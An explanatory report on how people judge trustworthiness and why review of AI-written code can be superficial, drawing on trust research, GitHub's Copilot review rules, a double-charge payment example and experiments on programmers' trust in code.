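# How people judge trustworthiness, and why review of AI-written code can be superficial

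## What trust, reliance and code review mean

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a computer program before the change becomes part of it. The reviewer looks for mistakes, asks questions, and accepts the change or sends it back. In the 1970s, developers did this in formal meetings called code inspections, according to *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026). In the 1990s and 2000s, developers took up pair programming, in which two people work on the same code at the same time, and as teams spread over several sites, the discussion moved to online tools that let people take part at different times. Dorner and colleagues surveyed 100 developers at five companies, including SAP and Ericsson, and found that the median respondent spent about three hours a week on review.

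Reviewers can't check everything in three hours a week, so they have to decide how closely to read each change, based partly on what they think of its author. As AI systems write a growing share of new code at Google and other companies, reviewers increasingly have to make that decision about an author they can't know the way they know a colleague.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The most widely used definition of trust comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. Being vulnerable means having something to lose, so trusting someone is different from finding them predictable. For example, employees can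 predict the reaction of a boss who always punishes people for reporting bad news, but they don't trust the boss enough to report it.

Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a quality of the party whom somebody might trust. Mayer and colleagues reduced a long list of proposed ingredients to three:

- Ability is skill within some particular domain. It does not carry over automatically: a fine analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer.
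- Benevolence is the wish to do good to the person trusting, apart from any profit in it.
- Integrity is adherence to principles which the person trusting finds acceptable.

Someone can have some of these qualities and lack others. A programmer may write excellent code and be honest about which parts are untested, yet not care about the team that has to maintain it. Trust depends on how people perceive these qualities, which they judge from trust cues, meaning observable features such as reputation or neat formatting. People also differ in their general propensity to trust, which matters most when they know nothing yet about the other party.

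Reliance is acting on the output of a person or a tool, whether or not one claims to trust it. Mayer and colleagues made a similar distinction between being willing to take a risk and taking it. In their model, a person takes the risk if their trust is greater than the risk they perceive. They treated monitoring as the opposite of taking the risk. By that reasoning, a reviewer relies less on a change's author by reading the change carefully, and relies on the author completely by approving it unread.

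Such a reviewer may not trust the author. In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people work with automated systems, Lee and See (2004) classed trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and noted that workload, lack of time and self-confidence also affect behaviour. A reviewer with forty changes waiting may approve code with little scrutiny even if they distrust its source.

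Whether a person can trust a program depends on how trust is defined. Mayer and colleagues restricted their definition to parties that people perceive as acting with a will of their own. By that definition, a farmer who sows a field takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. Lee and See loosened the restriction, defining trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They replaced ability with performance (how well the system has worked), integrity with process (whether its algorithms suit the situation), and benevolence with purpose (what its designers built it to do). The last replacement fits least well, because any good intentions are the designers', and users can take them into account only if somebody has told them what the designers intended.

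Lee and See defined calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Reliance can also be calibrated, by matching how far a person relies on a source to how reliable it is, and this bears more directly on review. People can rely on a system too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* over-relied on an automated navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills under-relied on automated controllers, rejecting them and losing the benefit. For code review, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) defines over-reliance as approving plausible code without adequate scrutiny, and under-reliance as rejecting useful code despite sufficient evidence that it works. More suspicion therefore does not always improve review.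 A single well-judged level of trust is not enough either, because Lee and See also wanted trust to have good resolution, meaning that it rises and falls with capability. A reviewer who gives everything from one source the same moderate scrutiny will check its easy work too much and its hard work too little.

How closely people read also depends on how much effort they are prepared to make. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, distinguished two ways of judging a message, and researchers have since applied the distinction to programmers reading code. In systematic processing people work through the content itself, while in heuristic processing they rely on cues and rules of thumb, such as "experts know best". Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2012), in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, explained that people prefer heuristic processing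 because it takes less effort. They turn to systematic processing when the cues leave them less confident than they want to be, provided they have the time and knowledge for it. In Chaiken's first experiment students read an interview with a university administrator who was either warm or rude about undergraduates and who gave either two or six arguments for a proposal. Students who expected to discuss the proposal later were more persuaded by six arguments than by two, and the administrator's manner made no difference to them. Students with no such expectation were more persuaded by the warm administrator, and the number of arguments made no difference. The two kinds of processing are not always easy to separate, since the 2012 chapter lists the number of arguments among the cues that people can use as a shortcut, and they can also operate together. Shortcuts are often sensible, but Chaiken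 warned that relying on them too much leads people to accept what they would have rejected after careful reading, and to reject what they would have accepted.

### How a change gets into a program

Most teams now review code through pull requests. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes that someone submits for review before merging them into a project. On GitHub, a widely used website for storing and sharing code, the programmer first creates a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main version unchanged, and saves changes there in steps called commits. The programmer then opens a pull request so that colleagues can see the proposal. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the pull request page includes a description and discussion, the list of commits, the results of automated checks, and the diff, which shows the lines added and removed.

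The automated checks usually run as soon as the changes arrive. Some look at formatting or scan for security problems. Others are tests, small programs that run the new code on chosen inputs and compare the output with the expected result. A passing test is evidence about the cases its author thought of.

A reviewer then reads the change and can comment on single lines. According to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*, the reviewer finishes with a general comment, an approval, or a request for changes. If changes are requested, the author revises the code and the checks run again. Administrators can make approval compulsory. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* describes a common rule that requires at least one approving review and a pass on every required check before the merge button is enabled. Under this rule, an approval given after five seconds counts the same as one given after an hour's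 reading.

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs tests and opens pull requests with limited human direction. With GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, for example, a developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent works on it in a temporary computing environment, where it can search the existing code, change it and run the tests. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, a developer using an ordinary AI assistant has to create the branch, write the commit messages, push the changes, and open and describe the pull request. The agent can do most of this instead.

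A person who writes a change has normally worked through it before the reviewer sees it, but when an agent writes the change, the reviewer may be the first person to read it. The tests and the description may also come from the same system as the code. Rahman and colleagues note that reviewers can be left unsure whether the submitter understands the implementation or whether generated tests give any real assurance. The code's provenance, meaning who or what produced it, also becomes less clear, because people prompt, edit and submit code that is largely machine-made. Rahman and colleagues call a pull request AI-authored when an AI system produced a substantial part of it, and point out that reviewers mostly have to infer this.

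GitHub's default rules require some human attention. Where a project requires approvals, the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the change does not count, and GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that another reviewer must approve it. Automated workflows, including tests, also do not run until a person clicks a button to allow them. Administrators can now relax some of these rules. In March 2026, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced that they could remove the click so that test results arrive sooner. In September, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that GitHub's AI reviewer can submit an approval that counts towards the required number. This feature is in public preview and off by default. If an administrator turns it on, a team that requires a single approval can merge a change that no human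 reviewer has approved.

### A payment that goes through twice

Suppose an online shop loses sales because its requests to a payment company sometimes time out. For example, the shop's server requests a $40 charge and gets no reply within the time limit. A developer asks a coding agent to fix this, and the agent writes a change that resends the request after a timeout. The code is short and tidy, a comment explains the retry, and all the tests pass.

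*Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, an article by Leach for the payment company Stripe, lists three ways a call between two machines can fail. The connection may never open, the call may break off while the server is still doing the work, or the server may finish the work but the connection may drop before the reply gets back. After a timeout, the shop often cannot tell which of these has happened. Sending the request again is right if the connection never opened, but if the payment company has already charged the card and only the reply was lost, the retry charges the customer another $40.

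The agent's tests miss this because they cover only failures that occur before the server acts. They replace the payment company with a stand-in that refuses the first connection and accepts the second, and they correctly confirm that this produces one charge.

The standard fix is an idempotency key, a unique identifier that the shop creates for the payment and sends with every attempt. If the server has already carried out a request with that key, it returns the stored result instead of charging the card again. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells developers to retry with the same key and parameters within 24 hours of the original request, and warns that a new key can start a second operation. Code that generated a new key for each attempt would seem to solve the problem but would still charge the card twice.

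The defect in the agent's diff is an omission, so nothing in the diff looks wrong. Reviewers find it through systematic processing, by asking what the payment company's server might have done before the timeout. For a reviewer who does not ask, the tidy code, the comment and the passing tests are all cues that favour approval. Approving the change because of these cues is over-reliance, while rejecting a version that reuses the key correctly, merely because an AI wrote it, would be under-reliance.

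### What makes a review superficial

Calling a review "superficial" is a judgement, so researchers who study review need something they can count. They can collect two measures from project records with little effort, even for thousands of pull requests. The first is review coverage, the share of pull requests that receive at least one recorded review. The second is the number of silent approvals, which are approvals without a comment.

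Closer observation usually requires an experiment. The simplest measure is reading time. In the experiment Chaiken published in 1980, the experimenter secretly timed the students to see how much effort they put into the text. Eye trackers also record where a reader looked, and can detect wide scanning, in which the reader looks over much of the code but dwells on little of it. Experimenters can also plant a known fault and count the reviewers who miss it. Accepting a proposed change that is wrong is called over-compliance.

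These measures can conflict. Suppose one reviewer spends twenty minutes on the payment change, leaves six comments about variable names, misses the double charge and approves the change. Another, who has built payment systems before, looks for the key, finds none, and requests changes in under a minute. The first review scores much better on reading time and comments, even though only the second caught the problem. An approval without comments may come from someone who ran the code, tried to break it and had nothing to add. Scanning widely may be a sensible first step before reading the risky part. Even a missing review is ambiguous, more so since March 2026, when GitHub announced in *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) that developers could read the agent's full diff and ask for revisions before any pull request exists. Careful reading at that stage may not appear in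 the pull request's review record.

The number of missed defects comes closest to measuring what people want to know, but it depends on how hard the planted defects are to find, and outside an experiment nobody has a full list of the defects that reviewers missed. A reviewer who rejects every change misses no defects, so a fair experiment must also include changes without defects and count how many the reviewer rejects.

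## How people judge whether another person can be trusted

Suppose a colleague, rather than a coding agent, had written the change that resends a payment after a timeout. Before opening it, the reviewer would already know whether the colleague's earlier changes broke anything, what the rest of the team thinks of her, whether she has worked on payments before, and how sure she sounded when she asked for the review. People treat this information as evidence of the author's ability, benevolence and integrity, which they can't observe directly, though it isn't evidence about the code itself.

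*Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity* (Colquitt, Scott and LePine, 2007) combined 132 samples of adults, mostly judging their leaders or co-workers, to measure how strongly each of these perceptions is related to trust. On a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one), and after correction for measurement error, trust correlated at 0.67 with perceived ability, 0.63 with benevolence and 0.62 with integrity. It correlated at only 0.27 with a person's general propensity to trust, so trust depends much more on what people think of a colleague than on their own temperament. The three perceptions overlap heavily, since people who think a colleague is able tend to think she is honest too. Each still made its own contribution to trust after the overlap was removed statistically, and ability made the largest.

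Trust also correlated at 0.42 with risk-taking behaviour, which included delegating an important task, deferring to the other person and choosing not to monitor them. But this figure comes from only 13 samples and 1,384 people, and many of the studies in the meta-analysis measured everything at once, often by asking the same person. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether trust makes people monitor less, or whether people who have stopped monitoring a colleague come to say that they trust her. It also doesn't show that people's perceptions of each other are correct, which depends on how good the cues are.

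### Track record and reputation

A track record is the most direct cue to ability, because past work is a sample of what someone can do. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) reviews experiments in which even three-year-olds, given a choice of informants, preferred the one who had been accurate before. A record can also be evidence of honesty. According to the paper, someone who keeps dealing with the same people may gain by misleading them once, but their reputation suffers later. Some people therefore make a policy of being trustworthy, and others can see this from their past conduct.

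A person's record can mislead when the next task differs from the earlier ones. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, who can generally be trusted about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one, because she then has an interest in the sale, though she knows just as much. Matching trust to the topic and the circumstances takes effort, so people often fall back on a general impression that Joan is reliable. They also tend to explain a person's actions by character when the situation caused them. A programmer who wrote clean code under an attentive team leader may not do so alone in the week before a launch. A record also leaves out any failures that nobody noticed.

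A person's reputation is a secondhand account of their track record. In a small group it can be fairly accurate, because many members have dealt with the person and can compare their experiences. Gossip is sometimes wrong or malicious, but listeners usually know the person spreading it and can take that into account. In a large group, most people who pass on a reputation have no way to check it.

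The underlying problem is that listeners seldom know whether the opinions they hear were formed independently. Praise from ten people gives a listener ten pieces of evidence about a programmer if each has worked with her, but only one if they are all repeating what one manager told them. That evidence gets weaker as it passes through more people, because any of them may have been wrong to believe the person before. Sperber and colleagues add that reputations often grow as they spread, well beyond what individuals would have concluded for themselves. In extreme cases, when a revered thinker makes a claim they would otherwise reject, followers decide that they have not understood it. A junior reviewer who can't follow a famous engineer's code may reason similarly.

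### Roles and credentials

People who have never worked together often have to cooperate at once, with no record to consult. Meyerson, Weick and colleagues (1996), in *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups*, called the trust that forms in such groups "swift trust". Members have to judge each other quickly from whatever information is available, and much of it comes from roles. A camera operator on a film set may know nothing about the new electrician except what electricians do and that somebody hired this one, so the operator is in effect relying on the judgement of whoever did the hiring. Miles (2016), in *Trust Development and Performance in Self-Managed Teams*, describes new teams as relying on proxies, some of them provided by institutions, for ability, integrity and benevolence.

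Formal credentials are a more reliable way to borrow other people's judgment. Doctors, surveyors and accountants have had to demonstrate their expertise to people with more of it, and there are penalties for falsely claiming the qualification. A credential also avoids the worst weakness of reputation, because it is based on an assessment that somebody actually carried out. It fails when the assessment was lax or corrupt, or when the whole field is mistaken. Probably more often, people treat a credential as evidence of things the examiners didn't test. A degree in computer science is evidence that someone can program, but only weak evidence that she knows how a particular payment company handles repeated requests.

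It is clearer that people use roles to judge trustworthiness than how much weight they give them. Meyerson and colleagues based their argument on earlier literature and did not run an experiment.

### Expressed confidence

A person's confidence is informative if they report it honestly, because people usually have some idea of how good their own evidence is. The best measurements of this come from research on eyewitnesses. In a police lineup, a witness looks for the culprit among several people, only one of whom is a suspect. Researchers can stage a crime on video, show some witnesses a lineup that includes the culprit and others a lineup that doesn't, and compare accuracy with confidence.

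*The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017) describes one such experiment. Among witnesses who picked somebody, those who were at most 20% confident were right 26.6% of the time, and those who were at least 90% confident were right 84.9% of the time. But courts are concerned only with witnesses who pick the suspect, so the paper also reanalyses three older experiments, counting only those witnesses. Their accuracy averaged 61.4% at the lowest level of confidence and 97.0% at the highest. Picking at random would have been right about 50% of the time in two of the experiments and 67% in the third, so the least confident witnesses did little or no better than chance.

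These results apply when the lineup is fair, the witness is being tested for the first time, and the witness states their confidence immediately, before anyone has influenced them. Jennifer Thompson hesitated for nearly five minutes over a set of photographs before saying that she thought Ronald Cotton was the man who had raped her. The police then gave her feedback that confirmed her choice, and by the trial in 1985 she was certain. The confidence the jury saw was sincere, but much of it came from the police rather than from her memory. Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him.

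MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people assume confidence is a valid cue when they have no other information, but stop relying on it alone once they learn how well a speaker's confidence matches their accuracy. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues tested this in two experiments (*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, 2007), summarised by Jarrett in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (2007). In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript. Readers found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one when neither made a visible mistake, but less credible when both got the time of a thief's departure wrong. Each version had only about a dozen readers, so this result would be weak evidence alone. However, the 103 participants in the second experiment showed the same reversal after learning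 that two witnesses to a car accident had both been wrong about something else that day.

Judging how well a person's confidence matches their accuracy seems to be harder than noticing either one. In the four experiments of *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, children of five and six took account of informants' confidence and accuracy separately, but only the adults discounted informants whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

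Adults can miss the mismatch too, depending on how the speaker expresses confidence. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) asked 444 people online to choose a partner for a task with prize money at stake. Half read statements in which one candidate claimed to have beaten the vast majority of others in a practice round and the other expected to have scored below average. The rest watched videos in which neither candidate mentioned the practice round. One candidate sprawled with his arms across the neighbouring chairs and spoke firmly, while the other hunched forward and spoke softly. In both groups, just over two thirds first chose the confident candidate. Participants then learned that both candidates had scored below average. After that, 60% of those who had read the statements chose the cautious candidate, but 67% of those who had watched the videos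 still chose the confident one.

The pattern recurred with a different task and with women as the candidates. Tenney and colleagues attribute it to plausible deniability. A stated claim can turn out to be false, but nobody can say exactly what level of performance a candidate claimed by speaking loudly. In a later experiment, when the candidates' manner clearly referred to their performance, overconfidence did count against them.

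Competition makes confidence an even less reliable cue. *Leadership & overconfidence* (Moore and Bazerman, 2023) describes an "arms race" in which politicians compete to display more confidence than their rivals. If every candidate sounds certain, voters can't use certainty to tell which ones are competent.

### First impressions, and whether people are credulous

People form a view of a stranger almost immediately. In the five experiments in *First impressions* (2006), Willis and Todorov showed participants unfamiliar faces for a tenth of a second and compared their judgements with judgements made without a time limit. Sperber and colleagues report that the correlation was 0.73 for trustworthiness, 0.69 for attractiveness and 0.52 for competence. Longer exposure did not significantly increase the agreement.

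Quick and slow judgements can agree because both are wrong in the same way. Manner and appearance may reveal little about honesty. In research on lie detection, people have found it hard to identify liars from their behaviour, even after training or when the liars were three years old. First impressions may still be of some use, since people who want to be known as trustworthy can advertise it in their everyday demeanour, although people who only want to seem trustworthy can do the same.

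The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues argued that people accept whatever they hear and reject some of it only afterwards. They showed participants sentences about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When the experimenters distracted participants during the signal, the participants tended to remember false sentences as true.

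Sperber and colleagues object that these sentences gave nobody a reason to care whether they were true, since nothing follows from learning that a Monishna is not a star. When other researchers ran a similar experiment with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", people no longer accepted them automatically. Sperber and colleagues propose instead that people monitor what others tell them much as pedestrians monitor a crowd. Pedestrians enter a busy street without hesitation, but they stay loosely aware of everyone else and pay closer attention when somebody moves erratically. This vigilance starts early. In *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, Mascaro and Sperber (2009) found that three-year-olds already preferred the testimony of a kind informant to that of a malevolent one, about a year before children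 could recognise a lie as false.

The witness experiments support the vigilance view, because people turned against a confident witness once they had grounds to. But they had to see the error first, and in the video experiment most people kept their preference even after seeing the poor score. People can be vigilant, but something has to prompt them. That fits Chaiken's experiment, in which students who did not expect to discuss a proposal judged it by how likeable its advocate was.

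### Holding someone to account

Accountability differs from the other cues because it changes how people behave as well as helping others predict their behaviour. A programmer who knows she will have to get up at night if the payment system fails has a reason to test her change properly. A reviewer who knows this can expect some care from her without knowing her character. An informal penalty, such as embarrassment in front of colleagues, may be enough.

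This cue is better evidence of effort and honesty than of ability. A programmer who has never heard of idempotency keys will not think of using one just because her job is at risk. Heavy penalties can also discourage people from reporting bad news. And accountability requires somebody to trace the failure to the person responsible, which can easily fail to happen even in a simple case. In the experiments on overconfidence, people held candidates to what they had said but not to what their posture had implied.

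### The conditions on which the cues depend

All these cues work better when people deal with each other repeatedly, because they build a track record, correct first impressions, and learn whether someone's confidence is justified. This works only if they can see the outcomes. A software bug that charges customers twice when a reply gets lost may not appear for months, and until then the author's record looks clean.

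Sanctions matter because they discourage false cues. When people face no consequences for being wrong, careless speakers can sound as certain as careful ones, so listeners learn little from how certain someone sounds.

A record also has to belong to whoever does the next piece of work. People usually take this for granted, since a colleague who submits a change on Monday has much the same skills and habits as she had on Friday. But if a consulting firm wins a contract on a senior partner's record and then sends two recent graduates, the client has evidence about the wrong person.

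The remaining condition concerns the kind of mistakes people make. Sperber and colleagues observe that other people are wrong about as often as we are, since "we" and "they" are the same people. They are also largely wrong in similar ways, so how someone does on one task helps predict how she will do on another. Someone who can fix a difficult timing fault can normally be expected to manage simple arithmetic, so a reviewer who has seen her fix one spends less time checking her arithmetic. Similarity also helps the reviewer decide where to look. A programmer who once forgot that a payment might have gone through before the connection dropped will check whether a colleague has forgotten it too. This has limits even among people. A web developer reviewing a cryptographer's work may not know which mistakes a cryptographer is likely to make.

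## How programmers judge code they did not write

The developer who wants to stop her shop losing sales to timeouts could download published code that resends payments safely, instead of writing a fix or asking an agent for one. Programmers routinely reuse other people's code. This is a form of reliance, because any mistake or malicious instruction in the downloaded code becomes part of the shop's own system. She has probably never met the people who wrote it, so she can't go by how confident they sound or what they are like to work with, but she can look at the code and find out what other programmers think of it.

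### Reputation, transparency and performance

Much of the research on these judgements comes from psychologists and computer scientists working with Gene Alarcon of the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Alarcon, Militello and colleagues (2017), in *A Descriptive Model of Computer Code Trustworthiness*, interviewed experienced programmers about reusing code. They used cognitive task analysis, in which experts talk through real decisions and the interviewer asks what they noticed and what they did about it. The researchers then sorted the cues the programmers mentioned into three factors: reputation, transparency and performance.

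Reputation is what a programmer learns about code from outside it, such as its origin, its ratings and its number of users. Transparency is how easy the code is to understand by reading it, which depends on its readability (mostly layout and style) and its organisation (the structure and order of its parts). Performance is whether the code does what the project needs, efficiently and without errors. *The Influence of Personality on Code Reuse* (Ryan, Walter and colleagues, 2019) points out that reputation can influence a programmer who never opens the code. The shop's developer could see within seconds that a payment library has thousands of users and a tidy layout, but she would have to read it carefully or test it to find out whether it sends the same idempotency key with every attempt.

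The factors roughly match the qualities that people look for in each other. *Trust Perceptions of Metadata in Open-Source Software* (Alarcon, Gibson and colleagues, 2020) links performance to ability, transparency to benevolence and reputation to integrity. The link between transparency and benevolence is weak, although a programmer who takes the trouble to write clearly helps later readers.

How much a programmer needs to trust code before accepting it also depends on the situation. *A Descriptive Model of Computer Code Trustworthiness* lists customers' requirements, the organisation's resources and the consequences of failure among the factors. In an example from Ryan and colleagues, a programmer working on an educational website that holds no personal data may accept code that a programmer working on a nuclear reactor would not.

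Interviews can show which cues programmers remember using, but not how strongly each cue affects them. The researchers needed experiments to measure that. They based their predictions on Chaiken's distinction between heuristic and systematic processing, which Alarcon and Ryan (2018) had adapted to programming in *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Computer Code*. If a reputable source and a tidy layout work as shortcuts, programmers who see them should trust the code more and stop reading sooner.

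### Source, readability and organisation

Walter, Gamble and colleagues (2017), in *Developing a Mechanism to Study Code Trustworthiness*, prepared the materials for the first experiments and tried them on 12 people. They collected 18 classes (self-contained units of a program) written in Java and removed all the comments. They made some classes less readable by misplacing brackets, indenting lines inconsistently and making lines too long. They made some less organised by scattering related functions, obscuring the order of the steps and handling errors badly. Every class still ran and produced the intended output. A heading above each class gave its source as "reputable" or "unknown", without further detail.

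Alarcon's group then ran the full experiment twice, first in person with 53 professional programmers, mostly from the military or its contractors. The second run used 73 programmers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Everyone rated each class's trustworthiness from 1 to 7 and decided whether they would use it. Programmers who rejected a class also had to type a reason, and the time figures below allow for this.

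| Cue | Level | Trust, in person | Trust, online | Seconds per class, in person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Reputable | 4.59 | 5.08 | 203 |
| | Unknown | 4.08 | 4.60 | 175 |
| Readability | High | 4.85 | 4.98 | 171 |
| | Medium | 4.05 | 4.78 | 190 |
| | Low | 4.11 | 4.76 | 207 |
| Organisation | High | 4.02 | 4.59 | 191 |
| | Medium | 4.49 | 4.93 | 169 |
| | Low | 4.50 | 5.00 | 208 |

In both groups, classes with the "reputable" heading scored about half a point higher. Readable code also scored higher, by a lot in person but only slightly online. Once the layout had some faults, adding more did not change trust further.

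Programmers trusted the best-organised classes least, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They trusted classes of medium and poor organisation about equally. The researchers suggested that poor organisation made programmers study the code more closely, and that they came to trust it as they understood it. The times from the first experiment don't fit this explanation well, because programmers spent less time on classes of medium organisation than on the best-organised ones, yet trusted the medium ones more.

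The design of the experiment may explain the result better. The researchers combined two kinds of source, three levels of readability and three of organisation, and used one class for each of the 18 combinations. The six well-organised classes were therefore different programs from the six badly organised ones. One of the well-organised classes set up a server, and several participants said they would never take server code from an unknown source. An online repeat of the experiment used the same 18 classes, so it had the same problem. In a later experiment by the group, 54 programmers each saw only one combination, and they tended to prefer code whose organisation was conspicuously good or bad. So it isn't clear what effect organisation has. The results for source and readability have the same weakness, though the source result agrees with later experiments.

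The time results contradict the prediction about reputation. In person, programmers spent 28 seconds longer on code from a reputable source than on code from an unknown one. In Alarcon and Ryan's model, this is because programmers "select out" code. They use quick cues to discard what looks unpromising and read closely only what is left. A bad reputation can therefore save as much effort as a good one, because it gives the programmer enough reason to reject the code.

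Other bad cues had mixed effects on time. For code from an unknown source, average time rose from 116 seconds for the most readable class to 234 for the least readable when the code was well organised, but fell from 280 to 161 when it was badly organised. Programmers may have investigated a single oddity in otherwise orderly code but given up on code that looked bad in every way. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because each average comes from a single class.

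Readability did have the predicted effect on time, at least in person, where programmers finished the most readable classes about 36 seconds sooner than the least readable. They may have been just as careful, because clear code takes less time to read. Ryan and colleagues describe an experiment by Albayrak and Davenport in which programmers inspecting code with poor names and indentation reported more defects that did not exist and missed more of those that did. A tidy layout may therefore make a review both shorter and better.

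In the online experiment, none of the three cues had an overall effect on how long programmers spent on the code. The online programmers earned $10 instead of $50, nobody watched them, and the timer kept running if they did something else with the page open. They spent less time on the code and trusted it more, as Chaiken's theory would predict for people with less reason to be accurate. But the two groups also differed in experience and occupation, so pay and supervision may not be the cause.

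Ryan and colleagues asked whether some programmers are more trusting than others. They had 73 online programmers, apparently the same ones, complete personality questionnaires before judging the 18 classes. A general propensity to trust made no difference to whether they would reuse code, but programmers who tended to suspect malice were less willing to reuse it. Those who tended to think hard about suspicious information were more willing, though the researchers had expected the reverse. Perhaps they worked out that the code was in fact sound.

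Comments are another unreliable cue to how well code works, because they don't affect how it runs. Alarcon, Gamble and colleagues (2018), in *The influence of commenting validity, placement, and style*, changed only the comments in working code. The changes lowered programmers' trust in the code and their willingness to reuse it, and affected how long they spent on it. The comment in the agent's payment fix could influence a reviewer in the same way.

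### Popularity, and what it takes to fake it

A programmer choosing open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse, usually sees a project page before any code. Alarcon, Gibson and colleagues showed imitation project pages to 38 programmers with at least three years' experience. They varied the project's reputation and performance, each at high, medium and low levels. Reputation cues included likes, star ratings and recent downloads. Performance cues included the number of contributors, the technical description, and how many reported problems the project had resolved. Participants could not see or test the code, so even the performance cues were indirect.

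The programmers were willing to use 94% of the projects with a high reputation, 32% of those with a medium reputation and 6% of those with a low one. Yet they spent more time on the page and clicked more when a project had a high reputation, just as the "reputable" heading had led to more reading.

Programmers spent longest when the cues disagreed. Among projects with a high reputation, they took an average of 247 seconds when the performance cues were poor, 157 when they were middling and 144 when they were good. The researchers treat these differences as trends that others need to confirm. If the differences are real, they partly support the prediction that good cues reduce scrutiny, because programmers finished sooner when a good reputation came with good performance cues, though not when they saw a good reputation alone.

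The extra time did little to change the programmers' opinion. They rated the trustworthiness of high-reputation projects 5.74 out of 7 when the performance cues were poor and 6.16 when they were good. For medium-reputation projects, the ratings were 2.89 and 4.21. Programmers evidently noticed the bad signs in a reputable project and looked into them but mostly trusted it anyway, so measuring only their time would have overestimated how critical they were.

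If a good reputation counts for so much, a dishonest author has a reason to fake one. Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, tested whether faked popularity increases downloads of real software. GitHub users can give a project a star, similar to a "like" on social media, and some vendors sell stars for as little as ten cents each. The researchers randomly picked 100 of 622 newly listed packages for the programming language Python. They asked people they knew to star all 100, and bought 50 more stars for each of 25. The stars had no detectable effect on downloads over the following months. In a second experiment, they used a script to raise the median download count of some packages from about 20 to 100, which also had no detectable effect on later downloads.

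These results contradict the experiment with imitation pages less than they seem to. Alarcon, Gibson and colleagues changed many cues at once and by large amounts, and their participants had to look at the pages. Shen and colleagues added a median of 20 to 69 stars to obscure packages, and many programmers who might have wanted such a package may never have seen its page. Those who did may have known that stars are easy to get. Shen and colleagues also warn that their experiments were too small to detect a handful of extra users, which could be enough for an attacker.

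A reputation earned through real work is much harder to discount. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. Somebody using the name Jia Tan began contributing to it in 2021, did useful work for more than two years, and gained the authority to publish new versions. In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version with a hidden backdoor that could have let an attacker run commands on other people's machines. Part of the malicious code was in files that looked like test data, which few reviewers would have read. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor in March, before it had spread widely, while investigating why remote logins had become about half a second slower.

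Jia Tan's record accurately showed that the contributor could write working code, and other people reasonably took it as a sign of good intentions too. Ability is easier to infer from past work than benevolence, because someone planning an attack has every reason to do good work before the attack. A performance cue exposed the attack, and Freund noticed it only because he was measuring something else.

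### Repairs by a person and by a program

A programmer may also judge code by what kind of author produced it. GenProg, an early program that repairs other programs, starts with a faulty program and a set of tests. It finds where the fault probably lies and inserts, deletes or replaces statements there until all the tests pass. It copies the new statements from elsewhere in the same program, without any description of what the program is for.

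In *Would You Fix This Code for Me?*, Alarcon, Walter and colleagues (2020) asked 51 programmers to judge five repairs to C programs. They told some participants that the repairs came from GenProg, and the others that they came from "Bill", an experienced programmer working for a government contractor. All the repairs passed their tests. After the researchers excluded one repair with unusual acceptance rates, participants' trustworthiness ratings averaged 5.02 out of 7 for repairs attributed to Bill and 3.95 for those attributed to GenProg. Participants would have used 76% of the repairs attributed to Bill but only 41% of those attributed to GenProg.

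Part of this difference comes from the code itself, because the two groups read different repairs. The first group saw repairs that GenProg had actually made, and the second saw repairs by human programmers. GenProg's repairs often look odd to people. Participants made 81 negative remarks about how easy they were to understand, compared with 53 about the human repairs, and complained about their performance 90 times, compared with 42. Some of these complaints may have been fair, because passing the tests did not prove the repairs correct.

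There is also some evidence that the label affects trust. Participants were less willing to rely on GenProg than on Bill before they had seen any repairs, though the researchers had also given Bill a flattering description. In an earlier experiment, which Alarcon, Walter and colleagues summarise, the same group used only GenProg's repairs but told some participants that a person had made them. Trust in the supposed person fell after participants read the repairs, while trust in GenProg stayed about the same. People seem to expect more of a human programmer and adjust when the code disappoints them. To measure the effect of the label alone, researchers need to put different labels on identical code, as they have done in later experiments on code review.

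The 2020 experiment also varied whether the code had header comments, which made no difference. The comments described the whole program and were not written by Bill or GenProg, so they offered no help with the repair. The experiment did not measure reading time, so it can't show whether programmers who distrusted GenProg also checked its work more closely.

### Seniority and urgency

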